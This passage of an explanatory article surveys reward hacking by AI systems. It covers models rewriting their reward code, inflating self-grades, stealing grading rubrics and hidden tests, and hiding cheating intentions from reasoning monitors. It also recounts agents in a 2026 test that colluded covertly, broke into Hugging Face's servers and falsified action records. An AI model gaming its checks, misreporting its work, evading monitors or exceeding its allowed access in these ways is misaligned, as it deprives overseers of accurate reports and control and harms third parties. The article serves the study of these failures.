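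They also review signs of the same tendency in other developers' models, including some that the models never put into words. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so some of that reward had depended on the model taking its grader into account.

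None of this shows why a model wants to please its grader. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want to avoid being modified so it can pursue some other goal later. The definition Højmark and colleagues use covers both. When people first looked at o3's reasoning, many thought the model was just seeking reward within each episode, which they found less worrying than a hidden long-term goal. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues instead that the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

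The two motives would lead to different behaviour if the model could edit its grader. A model that valued high scores for their own sake would, like the hedonistic robot, have a reason to make the grader return the maximum score. If the model were instead protecting some other goal, it would care about the grader only while the grader could affect that goal, and it might prefer to switch the grader off.

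## What have real systems done when they could reach the code that scores them?

A language model working as a coding agent runs commands on a computer, and sometimes it can use them to reach the tests that score its work. Researchers can therefore observe what real systems do when they have an opportunity like the cleaning robot's.

How closely a case matches the robot's edit depends on what the score is for. get_reward() was the robot's own objective. A score can instead be a training signal, as in REINFORCE, or an outside test, which measures a finished system without changing it. Most recorded cases involve one of these other two kinds of score.

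### A heuristic that claimed credit

The best-known early case is Eurisko, a program that computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb. One of its projects was designing fleets for the war game Traveller. According to the journalist George Johnson, Eurisko stored each concept as a set of labelled slots. The Worth slot held a number, up to 1,000, for how useful the concept had proved. Energy Gun started at 500 and fell to 100 after Eurisko discovered that armour could easily protect a ship from it. Another slot, My Creator, recorded who had devised the concept. At first every entry was "Lenat", but as Eurisko's own heuristics produced new concepts, their names filled more and more of these slots.

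The heuristics could alter other parts of the program, including these records. One heuristic, H59, rose to the top of the Worth scale by giving itself part of the credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat responded by moving some of the code into a protected section that heuristics couldn't change, like putting get_reward() in read-only memory.

Worth influenced which heuristics Eurisko used next, so H59 was interfering with something close to the program's own objective. However, H59 falsified the credits, as the robot with the photograph falsifies its camera frames, and left the rule that turned credit into Worth unchanged. Nothing in Eurisko predicted that false credit would raise a heuristic's Worth. The program varied its heuristics and favoured those with high Worth, and one variant happened to gain Worth through false credit. The evidence is also limited to one anecdote about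 one heuristic.

### Models that could set their own reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) deliberately gave language models access to their reward code. The researchers trained the models in a series of increasingly gameable environments, then placed them in environments they had not been trained in. There, some models directly rewrote their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to do so. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. Neither retraining the models not to game their environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review these results in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

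These models rewrote a training signal, so an editing rate below 1 per cent could still matter if training continued in an environment where the edit increased the reward. In the two-action REINFORCE example, a robot that started by editing once in a thousand episodes would edit as often as it cleaned after about 25,000 episodes, compared with 25 million if it started at once in a million.

In the self-grading experiment that Africa and Ting published in November 2025, the models didn't need to edit any code, because they could simply write down a high number. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each had three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising a news article in one sentence. A run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, in one of three conditions:

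| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external measure |
| Honest | Yes | An external measure |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so any difference comes from whether the grade controls the reward. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so more than half of the inflation was present even when a high grade earned nothing. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition, while models in the Honest condition graded themselves about right or too low.

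Some of the 0.55 may come from measuring accuracy with ROUGE, which counts how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model that graded it fairly would look overconfident. The models also had no incentive to grade honestly in the Honest condition, because their reward didn't depend on the grade.

Accuracy on summaries stayed so low in the Selfgrade condition because each training update applied to the answer and the grade together. A poor summary followed by a grade of 1 earned the same reward as a good summary with that grade. But a model can inflate its grades without abandoning its task, as Mistral-7B did on arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75.

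By the end of training, Llama's summaries routinely received inflated grades. But the experimenters had given the models control of the training signal, and both models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in gridworlds designed for safety research. Training agents directly on the reward they could observe reliably raised that reward, but a hidden measure of safe behaviour did not improve and sometimes fell. The paper attributes this to optimising a stand-in for the real goal rather than to particular training choices. Because the gridworlds' designers made the visible and hidden scores differ, the result can't show how often such scores differ in ordinary tasks.

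### Cheating during ordinary training

In all of these experiments, researchers created the opportunity to cheat. Uuk and colleagues, who searched for studies up to August 2025, concluded that the main uncertainty had shifted from whether models could tamper with a reward to whether they would do so under natural conditions. They rated the claim that models hack their rewards "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability that the claim is true.

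Much of the evidence about ordinary training comes from developers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) surveys it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The survey reprints reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote while training on coding tasks. One model considered making a verification function always return true, which is very close to replacing get_reward() with "return 1". Another planned to report success without doing any work whenever it received the kind of input the tests used. In both cases, the model was aiming at its training signal. The excerpts show that models made such plans, but not how often they did so.

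Training reinforces any cheat that succeeds, along with everything else that scores well. Qwen's developers blocked some of the commands their agents used to reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the agents then tried to get around the block with other commands. Rogero sees some evidence of reinforcement in the Qwen team's comparison of training runs with and without such a block.

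Anthropic studied the side effects in November 2025, using the kind of reinforcement learning it applies to its commercial models. According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Rogero does not give the rates, but if the effects are large, developers have reason to worry even about cheating that does little damage in itself.

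### Tests within reach

Models cheat even on outside tests, where they can't learn from cheating because the test doesn't change their weights. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than it had from any other public model with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

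METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it can complete half the time. *Length* here means how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated the cheating:

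| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally uses the first method, which may underestimate a model that could have done a task honestly but cheated instead. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which made the interval so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The model could make the test nearly useless for its purpose without changing the scoring code.

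OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions. METR also found such open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. If a future model cheated much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

Rogero collects several other cases from 2026:

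| Model and test | What it could reach | What it did | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version of MirrorCode | The testing software | Tried to steal the grading rubric | About 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | The internet | Worked out which test it was taking and tried to decode the answers | 2 successes and 16 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | Known solutions to the tasks | Retrieved a solution instead of deriving one | 63% of successful solutions, from a review of 731 runs |

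These were all outside tests, and in each case the model raised its score by going after the answers or the marking scheme, without rewriting the scorer. This is reward hacking, but it isn't reward tampering in the sense Everitt and colleagues use. The 63 per cent figure also depends on the judgment of another AI model, which did the review.

Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use, where there may be no automatic score to raise. The research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of people working with coding agents, looking for agents that lied about having completed a task or weakened the process for checking their work. According to Rogero, Transluce found high rates of both, and nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

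It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another benchmark showed the same trend, except for Anthropic's Claude models, and a third showed less cheating from more capable models. Task difficulty also seems to matter, because some models that behave well on a standard task cheat on a harder version.

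### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove it had succeeded. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in.

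OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate through a shared system for installing software, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce a correct flag for any task.

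The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check that record, so the agents spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. Unlike the cleaning robot in the theoretical argument, which knows exactly what its edit will do, these agents had to guess how the scorer worked, and their mistake led them to do more damage.

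The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their actions and interfere with the scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for other runs of ExploitGym that might reveal how the scorer worked. METR concluded that learning about the scorer was a more important motive than stealing solutions. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal.

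The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, but by 13 July, when METR's investigation period ended, they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 per cent, an agent did make the record show a false result for a command. All the examples METR noticed were small trials, though it warns that more sophisticated ones would be harder to detect.

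Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, sometimes because they believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing and had little to lose. Over 90 per cent of the agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated for six days on OpenAI's premises. The three couldn't read all the material, which was far too long, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that it disclosed in the report any other removal important to the conclusions.

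The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour. Drawing on a presentation by OpenAI, Rogero reports that its models had been exploiting the same internal system for more than two months during training, at first to exchange messages and later with administrator access. OpenAI didn't notice until the system crashed in early July. It then fixed the weaknesses it had found and continued training. Rogero argues that this reinforced cooperative cheating. His explanation is plausible, but METR's evidence can't confirm it.

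### Telling models not to cheat

In June 2025, METR reported how often a model cheated on a programming task with different instructions added to the prompt. Rogero reprints the results:

| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

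None of the instructions brought the rate below 70 per cent. The small differences between them mean little unless METR ran the task many times. With 20 attempts per instruction, for example, chance alone would typically put the observed rate about 9 points above or below a true rate of 80 per cent. A plain prohibition wasn't enough to prevent cheating on this task, but the table isn't good evidence that asking for the intended method makes models cheat more.

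Instructions can still matter. In its 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says that the exact wording of a task and the prompts around it can influence how often a model cheats. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) varies the wording in experiments with groups of coding agents. One prompt asks the agents to cheat whenever they can, to help researchers find weak spots in the training environments. Others say that passing the grading script is the only goal, forbid cheating, or warn that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat. Even the neutral prompt describes ways models have cheated, so the agents don't have to discover the possibility themselves.

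Developers have also tried "inoculation prompting", which means telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is then following its instructions, so it doesn't learn to break them by cheating. Rogero calls this a more successful mitigation than training on human feedback, though researchers don't fully understand why it works and have found gaps in it. It is mainly meant to stop cheating from leading to deception and sabotage, so it wouldn't keep test scores accurate.

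When developers trained models with a penalty for written reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the models could learn to hide their intentions and continue cheating. The monitor is more useful if it only alerts people to the problem.

### Has any system rewritten the function it plans with?

None of the language models in these cases did so, but this is weak evidence that they would refuse. Like the REINFORCE robot, a language model doesn't use its reward code to choose actions. If a model in Anthropic's 2024 study overwrote that code, its weights would change only if a training program used the new rewards to update them.

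A model would come closer to the robot's edit if it changed its own weights, or arranged training that changed them, so that it pursued an easier goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were instead trying to get a passing score on a test. Eurisko came closer because its Worth values guided what it did next, but H59 only falsified the records behind those values.

The clearest examples are still the simulated planners in AIXIjs. Unlike the language models, they had a reward function to replace, and they headed for the tile that replaced it.
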